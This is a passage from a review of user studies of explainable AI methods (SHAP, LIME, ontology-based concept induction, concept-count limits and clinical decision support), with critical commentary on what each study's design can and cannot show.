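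The presentation may also have misled people. SHAP's plots rescaled their bars, so a feature with a tiny contribution could have a long bar, and some participants thought it was important. In *Co-design of human-centered, explainable AI for clinical decision support*, Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues consider presenting explanations a separate problem from extracting them, and a neglected one.

Jalali and colleagues asked 20 participants which home had been harder. Fifteen chose the first, often because they had become used to the plots by the second. None of those fifteen had answered the questions about the second home correctly.

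Participants next predicted the network's output for two homes that it had misclassified. They answered correctly 15 of 44 times with SHAP (34%) and 20 of 48 times with LIME (42%), close to the 33% expected from guessing among three classes. SHAP users often named the home's true price class, which suggests they were judging the home more than the network.

The researchers then added explanations of misclassified homes and of counterfactual examples, and the rates rose to 52% for SHAP and 65% for LIME. Showing people where a network fails probably helps them predict its behavior. But the test homes and questions were the same, so practice could account for part of the improvement. The study also had no group that saw no explanations, so it can't show whether LIME or SHAP was better than no explanation.

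### Preferred descriptions of photographs

The Trepan Reloaded experiment tested whether an ontology helped people perform tasks. For concept induction, most of the evidence from studies with people is about which descriptions they prefer.

For *Towards Human-Compatible XAI* (2022), Widmer, Sarker and colleagues assembled 45 pairs of photograph collections. Each pair showed two kinds of scene, such as gazebos and bowling alleys, with eight photographs of each. Each description listed up to seven concepts present in the first collection and absent from the second. ECII produced the ontology-based lists using a Wikipedia hierarchy, the combination that Dalal and colleagues later used to label neurons. The researchers merged lists written by three people into a human description. For a "semi-random" description, they mixed the two collections, split them again at random and ran ECII on the result.

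The analysis covered 296 people, after four were excluded for inattention. They saw two descriptions at a time and picked the more accurate one. Barua, Widmer and Hitzler (2024), in *Concept Induction using LLMs*, repeated the experiment with 265 people and replaced the semi-random descriptions with lists that GPT-4 generated from only the names of the objects in the photographs.

| Preferred description | Rejected description | Widmer and colleagues | Barua and colleagues |
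|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Ontology-based | 87% | 83% |
| Human | Semi-random | 97% | – |
| Ontology-based | Semi-random | 87% | – |
| Human | GPT-4 | – | 69% |
| GPT-4 | Ontology-based | – | 63% |

The ontology-based lists easily beat the semi-random ones, which shows that the search usually found terms that fitted the right collection. But the semi-random list won for 4 of the 45 pairs, including valleys and yards, where people chose it 74 times and the ontology-based list 24 times. The comparison can't show that the ontology helped, because ECII used the same hierarchy for both lists. Testing the hierarchy would have required a third list, made from the object names alone. Widmer and colleagues mention that they also tried another hierarchy, SUMO, with less convincing results, so the choice of background knowledge may matter.

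People preferred GPT-4's lists for 31 pairs and the ontology-based lists for 12, with two ties. For photographs of bakeries, GPT-4's list included "Bakery Shop" and "Pastry Display", while the ontology-based list was basket, bread, cake, ceiling, floor, person and wall. An annotator could have marked all of these objects directly, so the hierarchy seems to have added nothing. GPT-4 made stranger mistakes, such as listing "Public Transport" for a set of beauty salons, apparently because the object names included "streetcar" and "tram". People preferred the ontology-based list for that set by 66 to 22. GPT-4 was instructed to produce fairly general concepts, so its overall advantage may come partly from naming whole scenes, as it often did when labelling neurons.

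Participants judged which list better described what one collection had and the other lacked. The collections came from a dataset's scene categories rather than from a network's decisions, and Widmer and colleagues describe the classifier in this experiment as hypothetical. If a real network told bakeries from apartment buildings by the colour of the light, people would still prefer "Bakery Shop". The experiments therefore measure how plausible explanations seem to people, but do not test whether they are faithful to a network's reasons.

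### Descriptions of a classifier's errors

In a second experiment, Widmer and colleagues came closer to testing explanations of a real model. They trained a logistic regression to recognise scenes from lists of objects and sorted its results into correct and incorrect decisions. One collection might contain kitchens the model had recognised, and another kitchens it had missed. ECII or human raters described the difference between the collections, and 100 participants decided which collection a description fitted.

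The researchers measured performance with an index called $d'$, which is 0 for guessing. If a person doesn't favour either answer, the expected share of correct answers is

$$\Phi(d'/2)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A $d'$ of 2 therefore means about 84% correct. Ontology-based descriptions produced values between 1.68 and 2.06 across four types of comparison, and human descriptions produced values between 3.05 and 15.31. Anything above about 5 is practically perfect, so the size of the largest gaps means little. Participants also tended to choose the first collection, which would have made their actual accuracy lower than the formula gives.

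In Widmer and colleagues' experiment, people could often match ECII's description to the right collection of images. This result is more limited than their conclusion that ECII could help analysts detect misclassified images, because participants did not have to decide whether the classifier was wrong about any particular image. The researchers had already separated the errors using the true labels, which an analyst would not have for new images. The descriptions might be more useful to a developer who has the true labels and wants to know what the errors have in common.

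The researchers also removed ECII's more abstract terms before this experiment, to make its lists as concrete as the human ones. These are the terms a hierarchy is most likely to contribute. Trepan Reloaded instead favours general concepts. The experiment did not compare lists with and without the abstract terms, so it doesn't show which choice is better for people.

### How many concepts people can use

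An explanation made of familiar concepts can still be too long. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) examines explanations that score a class by adding up points for concepts, much like the last step of a concept bottleneck model. In one example, a bed adds 4.2 points to the score for "bedroom" and a sofa subtracts 1.3.

In one study, 125 people in four groups looked at photographs. Three groups had explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts and marked which of them were present in each photograph. The computer used their answers to calculate a score for each of four kinds of scene, and the kind with the highest score counted as the prediction of the network's output. The fourth group saw ten example photographs of each kind of scene instead of concepts.

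| Explanation | Present concepts recognised | Median time per photograph | Network's output predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| Example photographs | – | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

All four groups did much better than the 25% expected from guessing. The advantage of concepts over examples was under five percentage points, and could easily be due to chance because individual scores varied so widely (standard deviations of 22 to 30 points). The test also favoured concepts, because Ramaswamy and colleagues included only photographs for which the correct concepts would lead to the network's output. Anyone who recognised every concept correctly would have scored 100%, so the missing 35 points or so came from mistakes in recognising the concepts.

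Participants also saw how often explanations of each length matched the network, then chose the length they preferred. Given a choice of 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32, and 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a limit of 32. That limit rests mainly on preference, since recognition had already declined at 16 concepts and nobody tried the task with more than 32. Developers looking for a model's mistakes might accept a longer list.

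Many existing explanations far exceed this limit. Koh and colleagues' bird model uses 112 attributes, and some methods for naming neurons use more than a thousand concepts. Users don't have to check every attribute if the model lists the ones it found, but they can only correct mistakes they notice. At the pace of the 32-concept group, checking 112 attributes would take more than two and a half minutes per bird, and people would probably miss many of the attributes that were present.

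### Decisions in clinics

Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the impact of explanations on advice-taking*, studied how advice from a clinical support system affected healthcare workers, with and without an explanation. Panigutti had earlier helped to develop Doctor XAI, which explains such predictions with the help of a medical hierarchy. The study measured the weight of advice, normally calculated as

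$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{\text{final estimate}-\text{initial estimate}}{\text{advice}-\text{initial estimate}}$$

Suppose a nurse puts a patient's risk at 20%, the system advises 60%, and she settles on 40%. She moved 20 of the 40 points toward the system's estimate, so the weight of the advice is 0.5. Panigutti and colleagues found that advice had a greater impact when it came with an explanation.

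This is a real effect on judgement, but not necessarily an improvement. If the correct risk was 20%, the nurse would have done better to ignore the system. The study also can't show what an ontology contributes, because it compared an explanation with no explanation.

*An Ontology-Enabled Approach for User-Centered and Knowledge-Enabled Explanations of AI Systems* (Chari, 2024) describes a system that predicted patients' risk of chronic kidney disease. To put each prediction in context, the system answered questions about it with passages from diabetes treatment guidelines. Chari showed a prototype to a panel of clinicians and interviewed them. Their comments fell under four themes: the clinical value of the explanations, whether they suggested an action, their connection to the patient's data, and their connection to medical knowledge outside the model.

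Such interviews can show what clinicians want, but they don't measure whether the system improves decisions. The guidelines also serve a different purpose from an explanation of the network, because they can help a doctor decide what to do about high blood sugar even if the network's output didn't depend on it.

Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues asked ten sonographers to estimate the age of a pregnancy from images, with and without help from a model that explains its estimates with prototypes. On their own, the sonographers were wrong by an average of 23.5 days. Seeing the model's estimates reduced this to 15.7 days, and adding the explanations reduced it to 14.3. The second reduction was not statistically significant, and some sonographers did worse with explanations than without. With only ten people, the study could have missed a modest benefit from the explanations, but most of the improvement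 came from the model's estimates.

### Undue reliance

Explanations can also make it harder for people to reject a wrong answer. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 doctors and medical students each examined 80 chest X-rays with an AI system. They worked with three types of explanation and with none, and both the system's findings and its explanations could be wrong. Explanations in words led them to rely too much on the system.

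Expertise offers some protection, though the chest X-ray study suggests that it is incomplete. The trade publication Digital Health Insights describes a study of skin conditions in which a language model's explanations convinced lay people even when the image was unclear, but clinicians were much more resistant if an explanation contradicted their own judgement.

Neither study used an ontology, but the finding about explanations in words is a reason for caution about methods that produce them, for example by naming a neuron "self-employed applicant".

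The Trepan Reloaded experiment can't show whether an ontology increases undue reliance, because the researchers marked participants' answers against the decision tree, not the neural network.
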